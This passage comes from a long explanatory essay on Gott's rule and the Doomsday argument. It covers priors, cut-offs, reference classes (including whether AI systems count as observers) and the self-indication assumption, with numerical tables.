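3. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/T² for every T of at least a. Rescaled so that it adds up to one, it is a/T².
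4. The chance that T exceeds (1 + Y)a is the area under that curve beyond (1 + Y)a, which is 1/(1 + Y).

This is Gott's rule again, but now it gives a probability for one particular thing whose age you know. This works because, under the 1/T prior, learning a thing's age doesn't change your beliefs about what fraction of its lifetime has passed, so if you thought the present was equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime, you still will. No other prior has this property at every age. For example, someone who learns the age of Caves's 30-minute timer learns exactly what fraction of the half-hour has passed.

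In *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, the philosopher Yann Benétreau-Dupin points out that this prior gives a definite forecast whatever you assume about your place in the sequence. If you were convinced that we live very near the beginning, you would just predict a longer future. So the Copernican principle can't be the only source of the prediction.

Buch also objected that the rule fails for things with a constant hazard rate. Caves gives the example of an excited atom with a mean life of 20 minutes that has lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour, but the true chance is 5%. Gott conceded the point for atoms whose decay rate we know, but said that his rule holds when the rate is unknown and every order of magnitude for it is equally likely.

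### Why 1/T?

Harold Jeffreys, who posed the tram puzzle, recommended this prior for any positive quantity with no known upper limit. It gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so a lifetime between one and ten years is as likely as one between a million and ten million years. Gott says in his 2007 paper that statisticians sometimes call it a "public policy prior" because anyone can use it.

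Gott also argued that if all intelligent observers used the prior, their results would have to agree with the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland reply that this argument is circular for anyone who doubts the principle. They prefer an argument from the physicist E.T. Jaynes, which starts from the idea that units should not matter to someone who knows nothing about a thing's time scale. Suppose you forecast how long a geyser will last and then notice that your stopwatch shows years, not minutes. If you know nothing about geysers, you should keep the numbers in your forecast and change "minutes" to "years".

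That test does not single out the 1/T prior. A prior proportional to 1/√T would also pass, but it would give the geyser a 71% chance of lasting as long again, instead of the 50% that 1/T gives. Singling out 1/T requires the prior itself to stay the same when the units change, so that one to ten minutes gets exactly as much weight as one to ten years. This is a natural way to describe ignorance of scale, but it is a further assumption.

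Lampton used a flat prior, which treats every exact total as equally likely. This is also a natural way to describe ignorance, but it gives a very different answer. *German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World* (2014) explains that after the update, every order of magnitude above the observed number is about equally likely, so the result sets no upper limit on the total.

The 1/N prior gives equal probability to a total of between 10¹¹ and 10¹² humans and a total of between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. The random draw then makes the smaller range a million times as likely as the larger. Lampton calls this result "exactly what we put in with the priors", which isn't quite right, because the factor of a million comes from the draw. Under the flat prior, the larger range starts out a million times as likely, and the draw makes the two equally likely.

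### Cut-offs

The probabilities in the 1/T prior can't add up to one, as probabilities should. The prior gives every order of magnitude the same positive share, and there are infinitely many of them, both upwards and downwards, so the sum is infinite. Gott answered Buch that this does no harm because the posterior does add up to one. Caves agrees, as do Monton and Kierland, though they acknowledge that some philosophers of probability reject such priors altogether.

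Anyone who rejects them can impose cut-offs. Suppose an organisation is eleven years old, and you are certain that no organisation lasts less than a day or more than a billion years. Each order of magnitude then gets a prior probability of about 9%, and the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval for its remaining life is 429 years, the same as without the cut-offs. The lower cut-off makes no difference because the organisation has already outlived it, and the upper one matters only if it is fairly close to the present age. An upper cut-off of 1,000 years would reduce the limit to 297 years, and one of 100 years would reduce it to 72.

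### What you would have to believe about new things

In 2008 Caves called the Buch-Gott derivation "dead wrong". As with the long-lived shops, we are more likely to come across long-lasting things, and this cancels the 1/T likelihood. A prior that describes newly started things must therefore be proportional to 1/T² to give Gott's rule.

This is a strange thing to believe about organisations, because it means that the number lasting at least a given time is inversely proportional to that time. For every organisation that lasts at least a century, there would have to be ten that last at least ten years, about 36,500 that last at least a day, and more than 3 billion that last at least a second.

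Monton and Kierland avoid the cancellation by applying the 1/T prior to things that exist now. But, as Caves notes, a 1/T distribution among existing things implies a 1/T² distribution among new ones if things start at a steady rate. Their version is consistent, but it still implies the 3 billion organisations unless a cut-off removes them.

This is why Caves reserves the rule for things with no identifiable time scale. People have one, which the rule ignores when it gives a one-month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's baseball game. Caves thinks most human institutions have time scales too, though they are harder to pin down. He found a further 99-year wait for the Chicago Cubs not credible because players, managers and owners all stay for much less time than that, so a badly run club will probably have different people running it in 20 years.

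### An organisation eleven years old

An organisation's time scale might be a half-life, the time in which half of a group of similar organisations close. Suppose that the hazard rate is constant and the half-life is ten years, a figure invented for the example. The organisation's age then makes no difference to its prospects:

| | 1/T prior | Ten-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range for its future | 0.3 to 429 years | 0.4 to 53 years |
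| Median | 11 years | 10 years |
| Chance of closing within a year | 8% | 7% |
| Chance of lasting another 50 years | 18% | 3% |
| Chance of lasting another century | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% range if it were 44 years old | 1.1 to 1,716 years | 0.4 to 53 years |

The two priors nearly agree about the next ten years, because the organisation happens to be about as old as the half-life. Someone deciding whether to take a job there could use either. But someone who wants it to look after an archive for a century would get answers that differ by a factor of 100. We can't tell which prior is right from the organisation's eleven years of survival, because both are compatible with it.

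### Using many priors at once

Benétreau-Dupin thinks that no single prior can represent ignorance. Even the 1/T prior makes a lifetime of 1 to 100 years twice as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 years, and someone with no idea how long a thing lasts has no reason to believe that. He proposes representing ignorance by a set of priors. You update each one by Bayes's rule and accept only the conclusions on which they all agree.

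He applies this to the total number of humans, N, using priors proportional to 1/N^γ with γ greater than 1. He claims that as γ approaches 1, the 95% upper limit on N grows without bound, so the set of priors as a whole gives no prediction. His algebra is mistaken. If your birth rank is r, the posterior chance that N exceeds x is (r/x)^γ, so the 95% limit is r × 20^(1/γ), which approaches 20r as γ approaches 1. Under every prior in his set, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that N is below the press's limit of 2.34 trillion humans.

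His conclusion can still be rescued, because the conditions he sets for the priors allow much flatter ones. He requires them to fall as N grows, but wants the set to include some that fall as slowly as you like. Take a prior that is almost flat up to some maximum total, M, and zero beyond it. The 95% limit is then about r × (M/r)^0.95, which grows with M. For a rank of 117 billion:

| Prior for the total number of humans | 95% upper limit |
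|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/N² | 523 billion |
| Proportional to 1/N | 2.34 trillion |
| Almost flat up to 10¹⁵ | 640 trillion |
| Almost flat up to 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Almost flat up to 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |

For any limit you propose, if M is large enough, one of the priors puts most of its probability above that limit. The only conclusion that holds under all the priors is that the total is at least 117 billion, which we already knew.

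The Carter-Leslie shift still holds when we use the whole set of priors, because every prior in it is multiplied by the same 1/N. Someone who uses the whole set still concludes that learning their birth rank multiplies the odds of a total of exactly 200 billion, relative to exactly 200 trillion, by 1,000. But they can't say how probable either total was in the first place. This seems a fair description of complete ignorance, although few people who have thought about human extinction are completely ignorant about it.

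### How quickly does evidence take over?

It doesn't take much evidence to replace the 1/T prior. Return to the eleven-year-old organisation, and suppose that its hazard rate is constant but unknown, with every order of magnitude equally likely. This is the case for which Gott defended his rule against Buch. Now you find the records of n similar organisations that have closed, whose lifetimes add up to s years. If they had the same hazard rate as yours, the chance that yours lasts another y years is

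((a + s) / (a + s + y))^(n + 1).

With no records, this is Gott's rule. If the closed organisations lasted 14.4 years on average, which is the mean that goes with a ten-year half-life, the upper end of the 95% range changes as follows:

| Closed organisations on record | Upper limit at age 11 | Upper limit at age 44 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 429 years | 1,716 years |
| 1 | 135 years | 311 years |
| 3 | 82 years | 132 years |
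| 10 | 62 years | 75 years |
| Very many | 53 years | 53 years |

One comparable case cuts the upper limit by more than two thirds. With ten cases, an organisation four times as old has an upper limit only about a fifth higher. Ord makes the same point about human life tables, which combine millions of lifespans, so one more person's survival to a given age hardly changes them. In practice the closed organisations would not all have had the same hazard rate, so it would take more cases than the table shows for the evidence to outweigh the prior.

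Gott's example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared. Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the rules of the Constitution and the chances of re-election narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796, and Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott compares the estimates to measurements from a coarse telescope and a sharper one that both locate the same star correctly.

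The comparison makes his rule look better than it should, because one 95% range can fit inside another even when the two forecasts disagree sharply about the coming months. His rule gave Clinton a 64% chance of leaving office within 226 days, 25 times the 2.5% chance from the estimate that used the Constitution.

In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth within days and killing everyone. Gott's rule gives a 200,000-year-old species about a one in 10 million chance of ending in the next week, but nobody would lower the astronomers' estimate because of that figure. Northcott illustrates this with a standard way of combining two estimates, which gives more weight to the more precise one. If the astronomers' figure has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the other figure is close to zero with a standard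 deviation of 0.1, the astronomers' figure gets 10,000 times the weight, and the combined chance of a collision is 49.995%.

Northcott's objection works against anyone who treats Gott's rule as a rival forecast, but it fails against the Carter-Leslie argument, which Northcott also targets. Carter and Leslie would use the astronomers' 50% as the prior and then apply the likelihood of 1/N. A collision would fix the total at about 117 billion humans. If a miss would lead to 200 trillion, the odds become about 1,700 to one in favour of a collision. Northcott expects the argument to make a collision less likely, but it makes one almost certain. Evidence about asteroids can replace a vague prior, but it doesn't change the likelihood. Someone who finds odds of 1,700 to one absurd has to reject the random draw or find something to offset it, as with Schwarz's doomsday device.

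### Is anything that unfamiliar?

Defenders answer that the rule is meant only for things about which we know little besides their age, which excludes presidents and approaching asteroids. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks you shouldn't use it even then. Monton and Kierland quote his advice that "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some". He could add that, for all you know, most geysers last for millions of years and a great many are due to stop today, so you have no grounds for surprise when an ancient one stops in front of you. Monton and Kierland find this too strict. They agree that such a world is possible, but think it much more likely that you live in one where seeing an ancient geyser stop would be a remarkable coincidence. They also point out that you may need a forecast before you have the data.

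Monton and Kierland are probably right that a forecast is permissible in such a case, but such cases are hard to find. They admit that even their geyser doesn't qualify, because the Sun's finite lifetime limits how long anything on Earth can last. They also concede that we "often, perhaps always" know more than a thing's age, and that Jaynes's argument for the 1/T prior seldom applies in practice. They suggest starting from a different prior when you have more information, which is good advice, but following it means giving up Gott's particular numbers.

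The Soviet Union was 55 years old when Gott visited in 1977, and his rule predicted that it would last another 17 months to 2,145 years. It lasted another 14 years. According to Glanz, Caves's analysis implies that this was a lucky guess unless Gott knew nothing about the politics, history, leadership or industry of the Soviet Union or any other country. People also have relevant knowledge about human technologies, such as who pays for them, what they cost and what might replace them. The rule would suit an alien transmitter better because we would know less about it, although astronomers would still know roughly how long its star could last.

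Humanity is a harder case. We have no records of other intelligent species, but we know something about how long mammal species last and how often large asteroids strike. Northcott suspects that this evidence already outweighs any prior that the Doomsday argument could supply, though he admits that nobody can do the full calculation. Most of the evidence concerns natural dangers, and we learn much less from it about how long a species survives once it can destroy itself, or whether it will spread to other planets first. A vague prior is easier to defend on those questions, but Gott's rule also needs an age, and nearly all of our 200,000 years passed before we could destroy ourselves or spread to other planets.

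## Who or what should be counted, and from when?

To use a present age or a birth rank, you have to choose what to count and when to start counting. The resulting limit applies only to the class you counted, such as years of our species, human births or years of radio. Another class will have a different limit, and the two can differ enormously.

### Years or births

Gott's two-sided 95% range for how much longer our species will last is 5,100 to 7.8 million years if you count years, and 23 to 35,100 years if you count births at today's rate. The two forecasts are almost opposites, even though their ranges overlap. The chance that humanity ends within 5,100 years is 2.5% if you count years and 85% if you count births. The chance that it lasts more than 35,100 years is 85% if you count years and 2.5% if you count births.

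The encyclopedia article *Doomsday argument* treats this as a case of Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if you join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if you pick a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if you pick a random midpoint. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, also traces puzzles about observers to a failure to specify how the selection works. You can solve the circle problem by specifying how to draw the line, but nobody drew your place in history, so there is no procedure to look up.

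Births seem the better thing to count in a growing population, but a limit on births still allows our species to survive for millions of years if people come to live much longer, as Bostrom points out in *The Doomsday Argument*. His book also offers a version of the self-sampling assumption that treats your present moment of experience, instead of your whole life, as the random draw. Someone who lives for 800 years then counts ten times as much as someone who lives for 80, so longer lifespans would no longer let our species survive longer under the limit.

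### Four starting dates

The starting date matters just as much. "Technological civilisation" could reasonably begin with any of these:

| Start | Age in 2026 | 95% range for its future | Chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 12,000 years | 308 to 468,000 years | 0.8% |
| Industry | 250 years | 6.4 to 9,750 years | 29% |
| Radio | 130 years | 3.3 to 5,070 years | 43% |
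| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | 2.1 to 3,159 years | 55% |

The rows don't conflict if the four things can end separately. People could dismantle the last nuclear weapon, or replace radio with something better, and go on farming. In his 2018 draft *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin interprets his own list of classes this way. Animals have existed for about 400 million years and should last for hundreds of millions more, while large human populations and people who can follow the argument are recent and should disappear much sooner. He infers that we should expect something like a collapse of civilisation, which some humans and many animals would survive.

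That forecast is consistent, but the predicted order of endings depends entirely on the starting dates. Under Gott's rule, the newest thing is always the most likely to end first, whether or not anything threatens it.

Now suppose that one catastrophe would kill everybody and end all four on the same day. The table then gives four answers about a single date, and nobody can consistently believe that the chance of it falling within a century is both 0.8% and 55%. The right starting date depends on what you think the danger is, just as the start of the AI trend depended on what you knew about AI. Someone worried about nuclear war may want to start in 1945, because there was no such risk before then, but that reason doesn't apply to asteroids, which were just as dangerous to the first farmers.

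### Bostrom on the reference class

Leslie thought that the choice of reference class might not matter much, and that you can choose it to suit your question. If an urn holds balls in many shades of red, you can ask how many are pink, or how many are anywhere from pink to purple, and classify the ball you drew accordingly. Similarly, Leslie thought it was fine either to count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human or to leave them out.

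Bostrom objects that this leads to absurd results. If the class is everyone born on or after the day you were born, you are among its very first members, so you should expect it to end almost at once. *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* mentions the class of people who share your name. By the same reasoning, someone with a newly invented name should expect that class to end soon.

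Leslie's reply, which he credits to Carter, is that the prior accounts for such cases. The chance that humanity would end in the very week of your birth was tiny to begin with, so it can increase a lot and still be small. But Bostrom has an example that this reply doesn't cover. In it, you are certain that the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you give a 25% chance to that happening before 2100. Because both classes end in the same event, they share one prior, but they give different posteriors.

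Suppose, using invented numbers, that the only alternative is that humanity lasts another 10,000 years. Suppose also that two billion people have learned the fact so far and 50 million more learn it each year. Counting all humans raises the 25% to 79%, while counting only those who know about Crick and Watson raises it to 97%. Adjusting the prior can't help, because any prior still gives two answers.

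Bostrom concludes that the reference class can't be so wide that it includes rocks, or so narrow that it leaves out everyone born before you. You also can't use two classes at once for the same application. Many classes still satisfy these conditions, and he thinks the choice among them is partly subjective. There is also doubt about what counts as one observer. *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* asks whether the whole of human civilisation might be a single collective observer, in which case nobody would have a birth rank.

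Bostrom eventually escapes the Doomsday argument by allowing people who live at different times to belong to different reference classes. Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, explains that if past and future people are outside your class, you can learn nothing from their numbers. But Pereira considers such boundaries arbitrary, because if the date can separate two observers, so could any difference between their thoughts. Every thought would then end up in its own class, and this kind of reasoning would be useless.

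One natural choice of reference class is the set of observers whose experience you couldn't tell apart from your own. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) argues that any class must include at least these observers, but that even this minimum may contain exotic observers we would rather leave out. Bostrom's way of avoiding the Doomsday argument works for anyone who accepts that he is free to choose the class, but it gives a committed believer in the argument no reason to choose as he does.

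### Is a large enough class all we need?

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, provided the class is large enough for the question. They think the problem looks serious only because people write the calculation in terms of population sizes instead of proportions. They give intuitive arguments for this and leave the formal theory to a later paper.

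In their first example, Alice has spent her life in a cell, and knows that she was born in Wales but not how many people live anywhere. If her class is everyone in Wales and the United States, her chance of being Welsh equals the Welsh share of the total, so her birth is evidence that this share is large. Starting from a flat prior, her probability that Wales has more people than the United States rises from 1/2 to 3/4. (She is unlucky, but they regard this as ordinary bad luck with data.)

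If Alice widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the chance of being Welsh becomes the United Kingdom's share of the new total multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom. Her Welsh birth is evidence that both shares are large, and she can study whichever one interests her. Her choice of class causes a problem only if it leaves out people her question is about, for example if she counts only herself.

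They then apply this to the Doomsday argument. Let N_S be the number of *Homo sapiens* who will ever live, and N_H the number for the whole genus *Homo*, which includes the Neanderthals. If f is the fraction of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*, Alice's chance of being a particular member of the genus is

1/N_H = f × 1/N_S.

The likelihood for the wider class, the genus, equals the likelihood for the narrower class, the species, multiplied by another unknown proportion. Brewer and colleagues conclude that Alice can make two overlapping Doomsday arguments, one about the species and one about the genus, each with its own factor of 1/N. They admit that her birth rank is higher in the genus, so forecasts for the genus are more "optimistic".

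The two classes lead to the same conclusion about N_S only if f is independent of N_S. But all the other known species of *Homo* are extinct, so the total number of individuals in them, O, is fixed, and f rises with every future human birth. Since f is N_S/(N_S + O), multiplying it by 1/N_S gives a likelihood of 1/(N_S + O), which favours small totals less strongly than 1/N_S does. An appendix to the paper has a correction for proportions that depend on each other, and applying it here gives the same result.

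The table shows how much this matters by comparing humanity ending in 100 years with humanity ending in 10,000 years, assuming 130 million births a year. In every row, all future members of the class are human. The numbers of non-human members are invented.

| Class | Members so far | Odds by which the evidence favours the earlier end |
|---|---|---|
| People born since 1945 | 10.5 billion | 56 to 1 |
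| *Homo sapiens* | 117 billion | 11 to 1 |
| *Homo*, with 100 billion members of other species | 217 billion | 6.6 to 1 |
| A wider class, with 10 trillion extinct relatives | 10.1 trillion | 1.1 to 1 |

Someone who asks how many humans will ever live can reject the first row, because its class leaves out most of them. This is an advance on Leslie's position. But the other three classes are large enough, and they still lead to different predictions of when humanity will end. If the class is widened far enough, the Doomsday shift almost disappears.

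Brewer and colleagues offer a better basis for choosing between years and births. In discussing which kinds of star have planets with life, they argue for counting individuals instead of planets or civilisations, because only individuals have memories to reason from. This favours counting births. Their approach also allows separate forecasts for farming, industry, radio and nuclear weapons when those can end separately, but it doesn't help when one catastrophe would end them all.

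### If AI systems count

Leslie thought it unlikely that, within the next few centuries, human thought would be transferred to machines in a way that led people to call the machines human. Bostrom answered in 2002 that many specialists expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

If AI systems are outside the reference class, the argument limits only human births. Those could stop because everyone had died or because people had turned themselves into something else. Bostrom counts such a transformation among the possible readings of the argument. On that reading, the argument shows only that the change is likely to come before the total number of humans ever born is vastly larger than it is now. Turchin similarly sees no conflict between the argument and a future in which a single AI replaces all humans.

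If the class includes AI systems, it could continue after human births end. The one-sided 95% limit of 2.223 trillion further members then covers people and machines together, and how soon it is reached depends on what counts as one AI observer. Counting each model as one observer would add only a few hundred members, which would make no real difference. If each conversation counted as an observer, and there were five billion a day, they would reach the limit in about 15 months. Counting past conversations would also raise your own rank, by an unknown amount.

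*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilisations commonly build machine minds that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer may well be artificial. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) takes the fact that we are not artificial as evidence about the future. He counts all conscious observers at all times, the widest possible class. Animals vastly outnumber people, so being human would be surprising if every observer counted equally. He therefore weights each observer by the size of its mind. Under this weighting, conscious superintelligent AIs, with far larger minds than ours, would dominate the total if anyone built many of them. Since we find ourselves human, he concludes that we will probably never build one.

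The evidence doesn't support that conclusion so specifically. Suppose AI observers, however weighted, would eventually outweigh humans by 1,000 to one. Being human is then 1,001 times as probable if there are never any AI observers. There would be none if nobody built superintelligent AI, but also if people built a great deal of it and none of it was conscious. How you divide the extra probability between those two possibilities depends on your prior. Turchin's alternative explanation for why you aren't a mouse is that only beings able to think about the argument belong in the reference class. Superintelligent AIs could think about it too, so they would still belong in the class.

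Brewer and colleagues point out that we can reason about life elsewhere without knowing whether language models, dogs or ants are conscious. They also say that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up much of the conscious population. They add that this evidence best fits solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being. This is a good reason not to settle the question of machine consciousness by likelihood alone.

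An early AI could also apply the argument to itself. Suppose the total number of AI systems ever to have existed doubles every six months. A system that counted only AIs would find a 50% chance that its class would end within six months, and a 95% chance that it would end within 26 months. A person who counted only humans would find a 95% chance that their class would end within 17,100 years, even with the same information about the world. The two would agree if both counted humans and AIs together.

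The early AI forecasts a short future for its class because the class is growing rapidly, and the forecast would lengthen if growth slowed. The forecast also doesn't specify how the class would end. People might shut the systems down, or build successors that the early AI would not count as its own kind.

### The argument applied to itself

In 1997 P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne pointed out in *Nature* that Gott's reasoning should apply to Gott's own argument, since an argument has an age too. His paper is now 33 years old, so his rule gives the argument a 95% chance of ending within 627 years. The same rule gives humanity, a 200,000-year-old species, only a 0.3% chance of ending in that time. If the rule is sound, somebody will very probably refute it long before humanity dies out. Landsberg and Dewynne found this paradoxical, since a refuted theory can't be used to predict what happens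 afterwards.

The paradox depends on what it means for an argument to end. If you were 95% sure that someone would one day find a mistake in Gott's reasoning, you should distrust it now. Landsberg and Dewynne expected a refutation because they regarded the argument as a theory in physics, and thought that all physical theories eventually fail. But Gott's rule predicts only that the argument will end, and it might end because people lose interest in it, which would not make it false.

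Turchin takes self-application further by limiting the reference class to people who know the argument. He calls them "DA-Doomers", and reasons that anyone who wonders about their place in history must be one. Carter was the first, so from his rank of 1 he could have been 95% confident that fewer than 20 people would ever hear of his idea. Turchin reports a rumour that this worried him, and estimates that at least 10,000 people had heard of the idea by 2018. Turchin replies that an inventor's position isn't random, which is fair, but every reference class has a first member.

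Turchin dated the DA-Doomers class from Gott's 1993 paper, which made it 25 years old in 2018 and gave it an even chance of ending by 2043. Counting people who know the argument gave him 2036, and counting scholarly articles gave 2049, so he still had to choose a unit after settling on a class. He notes that 2043 is close to several forecasts of the end of the world, but his own principle is that a class can be used to predict only its own end. The DA-Doomers could disappear because a convincing refutation appeared on Wikipedia, or because people stopped being surprised at living so early.

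The writer Gwern parodied this in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025). The forum LessWrong was 16 years old and had mentioned the Doomsday argument 44 times, so the median forecast was for 44 more mentions, ending in 2041. The 95% range ran from one more mention, in late 2025, to 1,716 more, ending in 2649. Gwern jokingly credits "divine benevolence" for the median date falling so close to Turchin's 2043. The two calculations used different starting dates and were made in different years, and these differences nearly cancelled out. If Turchin had repeated his calculation in 2025, he would have got 2057.

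Gwern also warns against treating the first reply to the parody as a random sample, because the parody prompted it. Another contributor, Robo, reports having thought about the Doomsday argument more than once a day for 15 years. So if you count thoughts instead of thinkers, anyone who is thinking about the argument has a decent chance of being Robo.

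## Do our own existence and other civilisations change the result?

The Doomsday argument uses your birth rank as evidence, but not the fact that you were born. In 1992 the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks objected that if you might never have existed, your existence is itself evidence that the total number of humans is large, because a long human history contains more people than a short one. Bostrom later named this principle the self-indication assumption (SIA). Kopf and colleagues, the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, and Olum all used it to answer the Doomsday argument.

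### The cancellation

SIA multiplies the prior probability of each possible total, N, by N itself. Learning your birth rank then multiplies it by 1/N, just as in the Carter-Leslie argument. For every total at least as large as your rank, r,

P(N | r) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N).

The two factors cancel and you are left with your original prior, apart from the totals that your rank rules out. Take Bostrom's two totals again, with a 5% prior for the smaller one:

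| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| After counting your existence as evidence | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After learning your birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Someone who accepts SIA can agree that birth rank favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, but they think the Doomsday argument applies this factor to the wrong starting probabilities. In Schwarz's example of the doomsday device, they would go back to thinking that the unmeasured digit is as likely to be odd as even.

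The limit reported in the press, a 95% chance that the total number of humans is below 2.34 trillion, disappears too. It depends on combining Gott's vague prior with the 1/N chance of drawing our birth rank at random from N humans. If SIA cancels that 1/N, the probabilities add up to one only if you set a maximum for N. With a maximum of 10²⁰ humans, the chance that the total is below 2.34 trillion is about 15%.

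### Was your existence guaranteed?

Leslie and Bostrom discuss a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Doomsday argument's reasoning, the probability of heads is 50% before you see your room number and 99% after you see that it is low. Under SIA, you start out 99% confident of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and seeing the low room number lowers your confidence to 50%.

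Olum compares this with two laboratory experiments whose answers he expects everyone to accept. In the first, the experimenter tosses a fair coin and draws subjects at random from a large pool, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. You are a hundred times as likely to be picked after tails, so once you know that your room is among the first ten, heads and tails are equally likely. In the second, she has decided to include you whatever the coin does. Your being there is no evidence about the coin, so once you know that your room is among the first ten, heads is 99% likely.

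He thinks being born is like the random selection, because everyone in a room can then reason the same way. When the experimenter guarantees one person a place, that person can reason that way but up to 999 others can't. To apply the guaranteed version to your birth, you would have to think that you were bound to exist while most other people were not.

The pool of people waiting to be born illustrates the claim that we should treat people who might have existed like people who do. The claim doesn't depend on anyone actually waiting in a pool. If God fills both sets of rooms, twenty people are in rooms numbered 1 to 10, ten from each set. The two sides then agree that if you are in one of these rooms, you are equally likely to be in either set. They disagree only when one of the sets never exists.

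Treating the two cases differently has odd results. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, so both sets of people exist and the Doomsday argument fails. The risk of human extinction would then depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics.

Olum also discusses Bostrom's example of a nearby star that has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Suppose we firmly plan to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. If colonisation would raise the total number of humans from 200 billion to 200 trillion, our early birth rank cuts the chance of an explosion from 90% to less than 1%. The same would be true even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us. With SIA the chance stays at 90%, which is surely the right answer.

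### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is also a thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed cosmology down to two theories, and the evidence supports them equally. Both describe a finite universe much like ours, but one has a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable.

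Nothing cancels this factor, because the philosopher doesn't know her rank among all the observers in the universe. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe, and experiments of this kind gave the wrong result only once in a billion times, she would still consider the larger universe 1,000 times more likely and conclude that the experiment had gone wrong.

Olum mostly accepts this. If a single agreed theory described many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, you would expect to be in a large one. He thinks the same reasoning applies to universes that might not exist.

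But he also suggests that a theory's prior should perhaps fall in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. He compares this to a stranger who asks you for a dollar today and promises $10 tomorrow. You would probably refuse, and still refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promise grows. If priors for universes fall in the same way, the larger universe's lower prior cancels the philosopher's factor of a trillion, and the physicists still need to run their experiment.

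This could bring the Doomsday argument back. If you also discounted large human populations in proportion to their size, the probability of each total N would get an extra factor of 1/N. SIA and birth rank would still cancel, and the extra factor would have the same effect as the Doomsday shift. So Olum needs a reason to discount large universes but not a large human future. One possible reason is that we have ordinary evidence about humanity's prospects, but almost none about how large a universe to expect.

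Another defence of SIA is that rejecting it leads to equally extreme confidence. The LessWrong post *the unpresumptuous philosopher* argues this from a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on the first day only. If it lands tails, they wake her on each of, say, a million days, erasing her memory each time. If she reasons by SIA, she is almost certain of tails when she wakes. If she rejects SIA, she at first thinks heads and tails equally likely, but becomes almost certain of heads once she learns that it is the first day. This is a fair point against anyone who rejects SIA only because it is presumptuous, but it doesn't make the philosopher's trillion-to-one confidence any easier to believe.

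*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) raises a different problem for SIA. SIA leads us to expect a universe crowded with civilisations, yet we have found no others. Its supporters therefore need to suppose that some process prevents observers from arising or keeps their numbers down.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) proposes a method that gives the same answer as SIA without a random draw or a reference class. You use everything you remember as evidence, even the name of your kindergarten teacher. For each hypothesis, you estimate the probability that someone with exactly those memories exists, ignoring the further fact that this someone is you.

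Your memories include your birth rank. Whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, there is exactly one 117-billionth human, and that person has the same tiny chance of having all your memories. People born later don't raise the chance that someone has your memories, because they would remember a later birth rank. The likelihood is the same for every total of at least 117 billion, so the prior doesn't change.

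In one of Neal's examples, a sailor has a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. After heads, he has a child only in the port that a guidebook lists first. After tails, he has a child in both. You are his child and know the story, but you haven't seen the guidebook. Your mother was certain to have his child after tails but had only an even chance of doing so after heads, so the probability that you have a half-sibling is two thirds.

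Then you find the guidebook and see that your port comes first. You would have been born however the coin landed, so the probability that you have a half-sibling falls to one half. The half-sibling corresponds to the humans who may come after us, and your port's place in the guidebook corresponds to your birth rank. Someone using the Doomsday argument's reasoning would start at one half and end at one third. Neal suggests checking with your mother, who wants to know the same thing about the coin and has no reason to think of herself as a randomly chosen child.

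His method can also be presumptuous. It can favour theories with more observers, since a universe with more observers offers more chances for someone to have your memories. He thinks this preference is justified when theories disagree about how densely observers are spread through the same universe. His example is a 1983 theory by Marochnik that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, which appears to include the Sun. If this zone contains 5% of the stars, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere, the Sun's position, taken alone, would favour Marochnik's theory by 20 to 1. SIA and Neal's method favour neither theory, because both theories predict equally many observers inside the zone.

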